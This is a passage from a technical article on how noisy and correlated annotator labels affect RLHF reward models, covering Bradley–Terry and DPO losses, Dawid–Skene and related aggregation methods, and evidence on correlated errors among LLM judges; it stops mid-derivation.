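# Noisy crowd corrections as a hidden source of error in human feedback data

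## What human feedback data is and what counts as an error in it

Human feedback data is a record of people's judgements about text that language models produce. Developers use it in the later stages of training, once a model has learned to continue text from the internet but does not yet behave like an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the judgements and its predictions guide the training of the first. The approach suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which people recognise more easily than they define. It is also practical because, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

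The people who supply the judgements are called annotators. They include paid crowd workers, contractors, volunteers, and users of a product who clicked a button. Their care and skill vary a lot, and training fits the model to what they recorded, whether or not they were right.

### From an annotator's screen to a changed model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected feedback to train an assistant. Crowd workers chatted with a model about any text-based task. After each message, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful output and chose the worse response. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded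 comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so strong and mild preferences became the same kind of data point, called a preference pair. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, on a core dataset of about 140,000 pairs. The policy, meaning the model they wanted to improve, generated responses to many prompts. The reward model scored these, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody looks at the original judgement again at this stage. The reward model also scores responses that no annotator saw, so a mistaken click can affect much more than the pair it came from. Late in the project, the researchers gave crowd workers updated policies roughly weekly for about five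 weeks and trained on the new comparisons.

### Ratings, pairs and corrections

Preference pairs are the usual form of feedback, but there are two others. One is a rating, where the annotator scores a single response, often from 1 to 5. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products are a two-point version. Ratings are easy to convert into pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) converted the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's.

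A correction is an edit or replacement that a person offers as a better version of a text. Developers can train a model to imitate the corrected text, or use it as the chosen response in a preference pair, with the original as the rejected one. A correction carries more information than a choice between two responses, but it can also introduce a new flaw, whereas a bad choice favours a flaw that one of the responses already had.

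The source of the feedback matters as much as its form. Bai and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the freelance site Upwork. Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers vetted workers by their writing instead of checking their labels, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. Instructions also differ between projects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose 3,603 paid annotators, in five countries, were told to rely solely on their own opinion, which makes it hard to call any of their answers wrong.

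Volunteers and users work without a contract and usually without detailed instructions. A user may press thumbs-down because the answer was false, because it was long, or by accident, and the button records the same thing each time. Lambert reports that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between two responses with nearly the same content, and any answer to that question is mostly noise.

### What one label does to the numbers

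Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(annotator picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap between the scores grows, the probability for the higher-scoring response approaches 1. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

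Suppose A is the better response, and the reward model currently scores A at 1 and B at 0. The predicted chance that an annotator picks A is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B by mistake. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. This is 0.27 for the right label, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the wrong label, which narrows it. At this point, one wrong label therefore has about 2.7 times as much effect on the gap as one right label, and the gap stays the same only if right labels outnumber wrong ones by that ratio.

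Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. RLHF normally penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Under that penalty, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model's probability for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

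loss = −log σ( β·log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ).

If β = 0.1 and training has raised A's log-probability by 4 and lowered B's by 6 relative to the reference model, the implied rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The gap is again 1, so the two possible labels produce the same losses and the same 2.7-fold difference as before, and neither formula has a term for whether the label is right.

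### Variance and bias

Whether mistakes average out depends on how they would vary if the same judgement were repeated many times. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Systematic error is the part that remains after the random error averages out.

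Suppose a response deserves a 3 out of 5, and an annotator's repeated, independent ratings of it would average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The bias is 0.6 and the variance is 0.8², or 0.64. Averaging 16 such ratings cuts the variance to 0.04 but doesn't change the bias, so the expected squared error falls from 1.00 to 0.40. More ratings can't bring it below 0.36, the square of the bias.

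Preference labels need a slightly different definition of random error, because a choice between two options can't scatter evenly around the truth. An error in a label is random if, given the correct label, its probability doesn't depend on the content. If annotators err at random on 20% of pairs, the better response gets about 80% of the votes instead of all of them, but still wins clearly. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the content or the situation, so that it recurs in one direction. If annotators always pick the longer response, they will unanimously choose the wrong one whenever the longer response is worse, even with a thousand votes.

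Bai and colleagues found a systematic error of this kind. They had told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers still often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Asking the same people again would not have helped unless they began checking the links. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other patterns, including a preference for fluent but wrong answers and standards that drift over time.

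### Wrong by whose standard?

The example above assumed that the response deserved a 3. In practice, somebody has to decide that score, so a noise rate (the share of labels that differ from a reference judgement) is hard to interpret without knowing who made the reference judgement.

Expert labels are the obvious standard for identifying errors. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested the effect of this choice on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair of responses. Even when each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. An analyst who trusts the experts will count those disagreements as crowd errors, but the labels alone can't justify that trust. Trusting experts is easier to defend on a chemistry question than on a matter of tone. In mental health, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*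 (2026) attributes the disagreement it documents to different normative frameworks, so choosing an expert there partly means choosing a framework.

A majority vote is cheaper and is the default. It treats minority preferences as errors and misses any error that most annotators share. Its results are also less stable when few people vote. With two annotators in each group, split votes need a tie-breaking rule, and in Jha's data the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule.

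The remaining option is to compare annotators with themselves by asking the same question again later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues for this, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In a classic 1964 study of public opinion, many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. They had no opinion to report but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues think some annotation is like this, especially on value-laden questions, though they accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. However, repeating a question doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently from each other. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test while answering a different question from a colleague who reads it as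 "emotionally supportive".

### Disagreement as information

Two annotators who choose differently may both be right. Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by cause. In one pair, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed over whether they preferred the 356-word response or the 53-word one. By their count, over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity, or a prompt open to several readings. Factual errors and broken output played a part in 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers were interpreting why annotators disagreed, so these figures don't rule out carelessness in the rest, but they do make it hard to treat all disagreement as noise.

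Disagreement between annotators is worth keeping in the data because a reward model trained on majority labels can lose it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels, it gave the favoured response an average win probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed, and still 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Contested pairs got margins much like the agreed ones, and training on every individual label did not fix this. A policy trained against such scores learns one group's answer as if everybody wanted it. Developers who keep a record of the split could instead have the model ask a clarifying question, or fit different users differently. They can't recover the split later if they store only the majority label.

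Ghafouri and colleagues object that this presupposes real preferences on both sides, and that preserving random answers in the name of pluralism helps nobody. Which situation a developer faces turns out to be something that ordinary preference data can't settle. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for anonymous labels that force a choice between two responses. Three very different populations can all produce an even split:

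| Population | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | Would call it a tie if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with fixed, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie and has to pick | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each person gives one anonymous label, only the first column of percentages is visible. Asking people the same question again distinguishes the fixed camps from the other two populations, and offering a tie button distinguishes those two from each other. In general, the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people contradict themselves equals half the variance between people's average answers, which is the lasting component of disagreement.

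The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, so an annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to hold firmer views than they do. Lasting disagreement is not always legitimate, since a misconception can be as stable as a value. If every annotator is misled by the same dead link, the error produces no disagreement.

### Why the errors stay hidden

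Few datasets contain the repeated judgements that such a check needs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two judgements per comparison, but most comparisons in one of its source datasets had only one annotator. In many other datasets, each annotator rates a separate set of responses. PRISM, a large international dataset, assigns one participant to each conversation, so Jha could not use it to compare groups. HelpSteer2 originally came out with its scores averaged and the most contested examples removed. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual labels for it and for MultiPref. Commercial data is even less open. As of November 2026, Lambert knew of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

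*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the true reward on which of two outputs is better. Nobody has the true reward, so developers' standard check is to hold back some labelled pairs and count how many the model predicts correctly. Bai and colleagues held back 5% of their comparisons, but these came from the same crowd as the other 95%, so the check couldn't show whether the crowd's labels were right.

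Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 such held-out pairs, the worse response contains a fake link and the crowd always picks it. A reward model that has learned to favour links matches all 1,000 labels and scores 100%, while a model that judges every pair correctly scores 90%. A developer who goes by held-out accuracy will therefore keep the wrong model. Random errors make both models in the next example look worse than they are, but leave them in the right order. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, a perfect model scores about 80% and a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores about 74%.

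Errors that crowd workers share can be found only by checking against a reference from outside the crowd. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that researchers had written separately. It got 86% right, and its three confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, it scored a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers point out that hand-written text like this differs from the model's training data, so the crowd's habits may not have caused the mistake, although it resembles the workers' tolerance for dead links.

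Using different people for the training and test sets exposes quirks that belong to particular annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) recommended this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* after studying language datasets whose annotators wrote the examples themselves. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from people who had written none of the training questions. On a far larger dataset, the drops were 5 points at most. But the method can't expose a mistake that both groups make, such as approving dead links because they don't click them.

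## Theory: estimating annotators' error rates from their disagreements

Counting an annotator's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, but when several people label the same items, their disagreements give some information about who is making the mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates from such disagreements in patient records, where clinicians disagree and the patient's true condition is often unknown. Many later methods for combining crowd labels build on theirs.

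Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale, working from a standard form for each patient. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once, so each patient had seven ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the data with a modern version of the model. They estimated that 37% of such patients belong in class 1, 41% in class 2, 14% in class 3 and 7% in class 4. The anaesthetist with three ratings put class 1 patients in the right class about 86% of the time and in class 2 about 10%. The ratings left almost no doubt about the class of most patients, but the third patient, for example, had a probability of 0.39 for class 1 and 0.61 for class 2.

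The model treats those three ratings by one person as independent evidence, although a doctor who misreads a form once may well misread it again. This assumption is a much bigger problem with crowds.

### The model and its two steps

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item i has a true label, which nobody observes. Each possible label k has a frequency π(k), the share of items whose true label is k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j reports label l when the true label is k. With four labels, each matrix has 12 free parameters, because every row must sum to 1. A model of five anaesthetists therefore has 60 free parameters for the matrices and three more for the label frequencies.

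The central assumption is that annotators err independently of each other once the true label is given. If a patient belongs in class 2, one doctor's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. An annotator's chance of error may depend on the true label but on nothing else about the item, which is the earlier definition of random error applied to each annotator separately. The probability of all the labels recorded for item i is then

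Σₖ π(k) · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i. Multiplying this over all items gives the likelihood, and the best estimates are the values of π and θ that make it as large as possible. The sum over unknown true labels makes direct maximisation awkward, so Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm, which alternates between two easier steps.

The E-step (for expectation) holds the error rates fixed and works out how probable each true label is for each item:

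qᵢ(k) = π(k) · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), divided by the same expression summed over all labels.

The M-step (for maximisation) holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates everything else by counting items fractionally. The new π(k) is the average of qᵢ(k) over all items. The new θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that j labelled l, divided by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items that j labelled. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

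The E-step can favor an answer that most annotators rejected. For example, three annotators say whether the first of two responses is better. A is right 90% of the time, whichever response is better, and B and C are right 60% of the time. Both answers are equally likely before the vote, then A says yes and B and C say no. A's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B's and C's votes each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds become 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so the first response is better with probability 0.8.

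On the logarithmic scale, where evidence adds, A's vote has a weight of 2.20 and B's has 0.41, so it takes more than five people like B to balance one like A. Someone who answers at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is as useful as A, since a yes from that person is strong evidence for no.

### Where the error rates come from

In practice nobody knows the 90% and 60% beforehand. Suppose A, B and C have judged 100 pairs, and the first and second responses win equally often in every row of the table below. Then each confusion matrix reduces to a single accuracy. A common first step is to treat the majority as correct on every pair.

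| Votes | Pairs | Chance the majority is right: at the start | After one update | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 34 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A alone against B and C | 18 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| B alone against A and C | 24 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| C alone against A and B | 24 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A disagrees with the majority on 18 pairs and B and C on 24 each, so the first M-step gives them accuracies of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. The E-step then revises the labels. When A stands alone, the odds that A is right are (0.82/0.18) × (0.24/0.76)², or 0.45, a probability of 0.31. The majority label is still more likely to be right, but its probability falls from 1 to 0.69. The next M-step counts A as right on an expected 34 × 0.98 + 18 × 0.31 + 48 × 0.82 ≈ 78 pairs, and B and C on about 70 each.

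The gap between A's estimated accuracy and the others' keeps widening. At the sixth E-step, the estimated probability that A is right when outvoted rises above one half. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here it takes several hundred rounds to settle at accuracies of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60, which match those of the annotators in the earlier example.

With three annotators, a shortcut makes it clearer why this works. If two independent annotators have accuracies p and q, they agree with probability g = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which rearranges to 2g − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). In the table, A agrees with B on 58 of the 100 pairs, A with C on 58, and B with C on 52, so the values of 2g − 1 are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64 for A, hence an accuracy of 0.9. A's estimated accuracy is high because B and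 C each agree with A more often than they agree with each other.

The counts in this table are the averages such annotators would produce. Real counts would vary, and the number of agreements between B and C would typically be about five above or below 52. Since the calculation divides by 0.04, a shift of that size would make the result useless. Estimating that 0.04 to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 shared pairs. The method needs far less data when annotators are good, but it is also least needed then.

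### Simpler annotators, harder items

Much of the later work changes how many numbers describe each annotator. The simplest model gives each person one accuracy and spreads their errors evenly over the wrong labels. Pullin and colleagues also describe a version with one accuracy for each true label, and a hierarchical version that draws everyone's confusion matrix from a common distribution. The hierarchical version moves the estimate for a person with few labels towards the crowd's average. That suits crowds like Anthropic's early one, where about 20 workers produced most of the data and the others each contributed only a little.

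A single accuracy per annotator averages over the true classes, so it can hide a high error rate in one of them. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared methods on simulated annotators, with three labels for each of 1,500 items and 60 repetitions. When annotators' error rates differed between the two true classes, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. Weighting votes by each person's overall reliability did no better than majority vote. In another simulated crowd, of five experts and seven mediocre annotators, Dawid–Skene's lead was only about three points. In preference pairs, an annotator who tends to click whichever response is on the left has class-dependent errors. That person's confusion matrix has high accuracy in one row and low accuracy in the other, which lets the E-step discount their left-hand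 clicks.

Items differ too. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues introduced a model called GLAD in 2009 that adds a number for each item. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, annotator m labels item i correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αₘβᵢ)),

where α is the annotator's ability and β is larger for easier items. Someone with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but 55% of the time when it is 0.1. This stops the model from blaming people for doing badly on close calls. However, Whitehill's version keeps β above zero, so an able annotator always beats a coin flip. It has no room for an item that most careful people get wrong, such as a polished falsehood. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add two further properties of items, namely how sharply an item separates good annotators from bad ones and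 how easily someone can guess it.

### Using the content of the items

All these models use only the record of which annotator gave which label. In 2010 Vikas Raykar and colleagues published a method that also uses the content of the items, by training a classifier while estimating the annotators' error rates. The classifier's prediction replaces the fixed frequency π(k) in the E-step, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the revised label probabilities. In the example where A outvoted B and C with odds of 4, a classifier that gave yes a probability of 0.2 would multiply those odds by 0.25, making them even.

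The classifier shares information between similar items, so an annotator's labels can help estimate their error rate even on items nobody else labelled. But the classifier can also learn a habit that annotators share. If most of them prefer long answers, it learns to predict that long answers win. The E-step then treats annotators who follow the habit as more accurate than those who don't.

Spectral methods estimate the annotators' accuracies with linear algebra instead of repeated updates. In the table of 100 pairs, the three agreement values 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 are the pairwise products of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which are the values of 2p − 1 for A, B and C. With more annotators, the agreement values fill a larger matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are still products of this kind. The matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction that explains most of the agreement, then approximates the list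 of 2p − 1 values. The calculation is fast, and its result can be a starting point for EM, which can otherwise stop at a solution that is only locally best.

### From labels to comparisons

A preference pair fits the Dawid–Skene model if "the first response is better" counts as a label, but that ignores how much better it is. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2013 for ranking documents, combines annotator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. Each item x has a score s(x) and each annotator k has a reliability η between 0 and 1:

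P(k prefers x to y) = η · σ(s(x) − s(y)) + (1 − η) · σ(s(y) − s(x)).

With a score gap of 1, a fully reliable annotator picks the better item 73% of the time. This falls to 64% at η = 0.8 and to 50% at η = 0.5, whatever the gap in the latter case. Below 0.5, the annotator tends to pick the worse item. The formula separates two reasons for a vote for the lower-scored item: a close pair and an unreliable annotator. Such a vote is weak evidence about the annotator when the scores are close, but repeated votes of this kind on pairs with a large gap lower the estimate of η.

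Crowd-BT can work even if no two people judge the same pair, since a document that appears in many comparisons links the people who made them. A language model's responses usually appear in only one comparison, so they don't provide these links. The natural substitute is to have a reward model score the responses, which is Raykar's arrangement and has the same risk. RE-PO, a recent training method for preference data, uses a similar idea and belongs with the tests of remedies.

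Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used the spectral approach to train reward models for simulated robots in *Crowd-PrefRL*. Simulated users compared short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the method combined their votes into one label per pair before training the reward model. It weighted each user's votes using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of everyone's answers. Most of the users had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study measured in people.

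The researchers drew 100 random crowds at each of three sizes, 7, 11 and 15 users. On a walking task, the spectral labels were more accurate than majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. They were also more accurate than the best individual user in nearly all crowds. As expected, their advantage over majority vote was larger when users' error rates varied more, since equally accurate users should get equal weights, as they do in a majority vote.

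Chhan and colleagues then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, the spectral labels were about four points more accurate than the majority labels, and robots trained on them earned higher rewards on all three tasks. On two of the tasks, they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, and the spectral labels brought minimal benefit. The researchers ran each condition ten times and averaged the middle six runs, so these results exclude the best and worst runs.

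Another of their experiments shows how easily a difference in goals can be mistaken for poor work. Eleven simulated users wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights had opposite signs, so the method in effect counted a jumper's vote as evidence for the opposite answer. With a larger crowd of 110 runners and 40 jumpers, a clustering step identified both groups from their weights alone, and combining votes within each group gave labels at least 99% accurate by that group's own standard. The separation disappeared later in training, when the robot had learned to do both and the groups no longer disagreed. Researchers can also look for trolls with related latent class models, which sort users into hidden types.

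These conditions are favourable because every user labelled every pair and the simulation drew each user's choice separately, so users shared no misconception that the reward model could learn.

### Which way round are the labels?

The shortcut for three annotators gave (2p − 1)² = 0.64, so A's accuracy p is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, then B's and C's accuracies are 0.4, and every inferred label flips. Both solutions fit the votes equally well, so we cannot tell which is correct by collecting more votes. With K possible labels, any relabelling of the K classes fits just as well, provided the confusion matrices change to match.

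Choosing between the solutions requires an outside assumption, usually that annotators beat chance on average. Starting EM from the majority vote builds this in. Pullin and colleagues build it in through a prior that acts like eight imaginary earlier labels per true class for each annotator, 60% of them correct. A few dozen real labels will outweigh this prior, but it still makes the sensible solution more probable than its mirror image.

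Gold questions, whose answers are already known, give a more direct estimate of annotators' error rates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of videos labeled for what people can see and hear in them, holds the labels of a trusted subset constant and uses each annotator's errors on that subset to set their starting confusion matrix. In-house experts had no record on the crowd's platform, so the model starts each of them with the equivalent of 50 correct labels. This helps only to the extent that the experts are accurate, because their errors now skew the estimates for everyone else.

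Annotators who beat chance on average can still be wrong about one kind of item. In the earlier example, a crowd judged 900 pairs correctly and always fell for the fake link in the other 100. Because the annotators never disagreed, Dawid–Skene would infer the crowd's answer for all 1,000 pairs and estimate everyone's error rate as zero.

### When nobody labels the same pair twice

Estimating error rates in a two-label task requires at least three annotators who all label the same items. With three annotators, the general model has seven unknowns, which are two error rates per person and one label frequency. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. Two annotators would supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns. The overlap doesn't have to be complete, since both EM steps can skip missing votes,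 but shared items must still link each annotator to the rest.

Feedback data often fails this requirement. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically don't combine annotator identifiers with several people's labels for the same pair, and they suggest cost as one reason. Labeling an old pair again costs as much as labeling a new one. The problem is worse for votes from users of a chat product, because each user writes their own prompts. The company can't easily insert a gold question into a user's conversation or ask ten other people to judge the same answer.

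Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to do without overlap. The product generates the two responses with different models, one of which is known to be stronger. A user who pays attention should favour the stronger model more often than a user who clicks at random. If μ is the stronger model's win rate among attentive people and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

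P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2).

If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and a user picks it 60% of the time, that user's η is 0.5. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness is distributed across users and how attentive each user probably is. The developer then drops labels from the least attentive users. Cai and Li proved that, if μ is known and the same for all users, the estimated distribution of attentiveness converges to the true one as the numbers of users and labels grow.

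A user's η can be estimated from their votes only if μ is known, because a win rate of 0.6 with a fully attentive user predicts the same clicks as a win rate of 1 with a user whose η is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few dozen prompts, which is cheap. Even then, estimates of an individual user's η remain rough until the user has cast many votes. After 100 votes, the share of votes for the stronger model has a standard error of about 0.05, and dividing by μ − 1/2 = 0.2 gives a standard error of about 0.25 in η.

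The formula also equates attention with agreement, so a user whose prompts are so easy that both models answer them equally well will look inattentive. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always clicks the longer one will look very attentive. Comparing models can reveal random clicking, but not a bias that favours the same model as good judgement would.

### Annotators who share a mistake

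The shortcut can give wrong accuracies when the independence assumption fails. If A is still 90% accurate and B and C are 60% accurate, but C copies every answer from B, all three agree on 58 out of 100 pairs, and A disagrees with B and C on the other 42. The values of 2g − 1 are 0.16 for A with B, 0.16 for A with C, and 1 for B with C. The shortcut then gives an accuracy of 0.58 for A and 1.00 for both B and C. These estimates fit the votes perfectly, but the inferred labels are B's answers, 40% of which are wrong.

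This can happen without copying, for example if B and C read the same misleading instruction or both skip checking links. In general, B gets a lower estimated error rate than A whenever B and C agree more often than A and C do. An annotator who does the checking that others skip will therefore look less reliable than the others.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example where assuming independence does harm even though every individual error rate is correct. Two of their three annotators tend to agree with each other, and the third tends to differ from both. On one pattern of votes, the true probability of yes is 0.038, but multiplying the individual error rates as if the errors were independent gives 0.968. The gap is this large partly because the example is unusual, as the two similar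 annotators say yes more often when the answer is no. The vote pattern is also rare, occurring on about 1 item in 400. Over all eight patterns, assuming independence raises the error rate from about 13.8% to 16.2%.

They also proved that adding annotators may not help. In their construction, every annotator beats chance, but when the answer is yes, the whole group sometimes swings to no. If half of all items are yes items and the group swings to no on 20% of those, a method that assumes independence will be wrong on 10% of all items, even with infinitely many annotators. The best possible method makes almost no errors, because very lopsided votes, in either direction, occur only when the answer is yes. This method would not work for preference pairs, because showing the two responses in the opposite order should reverse the correct answer and every vote, so lopsided votes are equally common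 for both answers.

Much of the recent evidence on dependence comes from panels of language models used as annotators, since a model can label every item cheaply. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested six models on three tasks with known answers. Their method adds a term for each pair of annotators that makes their joint votes more or less likely than they would be if the two were independent.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Pair terms, same for both answers | Pair terms, different for each answer |
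| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

By the symmetry argument, only the version that uses the same terms for both answers makes sense for preference pairs. It scores three to six points higher than weighted votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is more pessimistic. Nine models from seven families labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and a label counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of k annotators is ρ, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. On one dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation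 could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Dawid–Skene didn't fix this. On that dataset it scored 70.7%, against 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another it scored 89.5% against 88.7%, and on a set of preference pairs the two methods scored the same. Independent annotators with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. Kohli tested whether differences in item difficulty alone could explain the correlation, as GLAD would suggest, and found that they accounted for only 7–14% of the shortfall there. Kohli did not test the pair terms of Balasubramanian and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a weighting scheme that used the correlations helped on the preference pairs and did worse than the majority vote on another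 dataset.

People's errors may be less correlated than models' errors. From the same data, Kohli estimated that ten human votes are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This estimate is probably too high, because the reference answers were the majority votes of the same crowd that supplied the human votes, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

More accurate annotators can still make correlated errors, at least when they are models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten fairly weak judges of preference pairs, which together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would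 have if their errors were independent. This may be because strong annotators get the easy items right and most of the items they miss are ones that mislead several of them at once, although the experiment didn't identify the cause.

Modelling the dependence requires knowing what it consists of. *CARE* (2026) analyses methods that assume one hidden variable, quality, explains all the agreement between annotators. If a second hidden variable also affects their scores, it distorts the weights. In a spectral method, for example, if a preference for long answers explains more of the agreement than quality does, the leading eigenvector measures how strongly each annotator prefers long answers.

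Votes alone aren't enough to identify which hidden variable is the true label. In the example where C copies B, the 58 agreements and 42 disagreements fit two explanations equally well. Either B and C are perfect and A is poor, or A is good and B and C share their mistakes. A method that allows for dependence between annotators can represent both explanations but needs information beyond the votes to choose between them.

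Hossain and colleagues found that the right correction depends on how judges' errors are related. When nearly all judges fail on the same items, it helps to discount agreement between judges whose errors correlate. When a small group shares a weakness, it works better to look for support from outside that group. In that case, the average correlation can even fall as the majority gets less reliable. No rule they tested was best in both cases, so they used, and recommend, a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose between rules. On eight further datasets of factual claims, this procedure selected plain majority vote every time.

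A few gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, can be enough to expose an inaccurate annotator. An annotator whom Dawid–Skene rates as perfect, but who is really right 60% of the time, has a 0.6% chance of answering ten gold questions correctly. This assumes that the gold questions include the kinds of items the annotator gets wrong. For example, workers who never click links will pass any number of gold questions in which all the links work.

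## Theory: which errors cancel out and which shift what a model learns

Developers usually train on labels that still contain mistakes. Some mistakes only slow learning, while others change what the model learns, and simple algebra is enough to distinguish them.

### Random flips shrink a preference

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator would prefer response A to response B. Suppose each label then has a chance e of coming out reversed, say because the annotator hit the wrong button. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip happened, or preferred B and a flip did happen:

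observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

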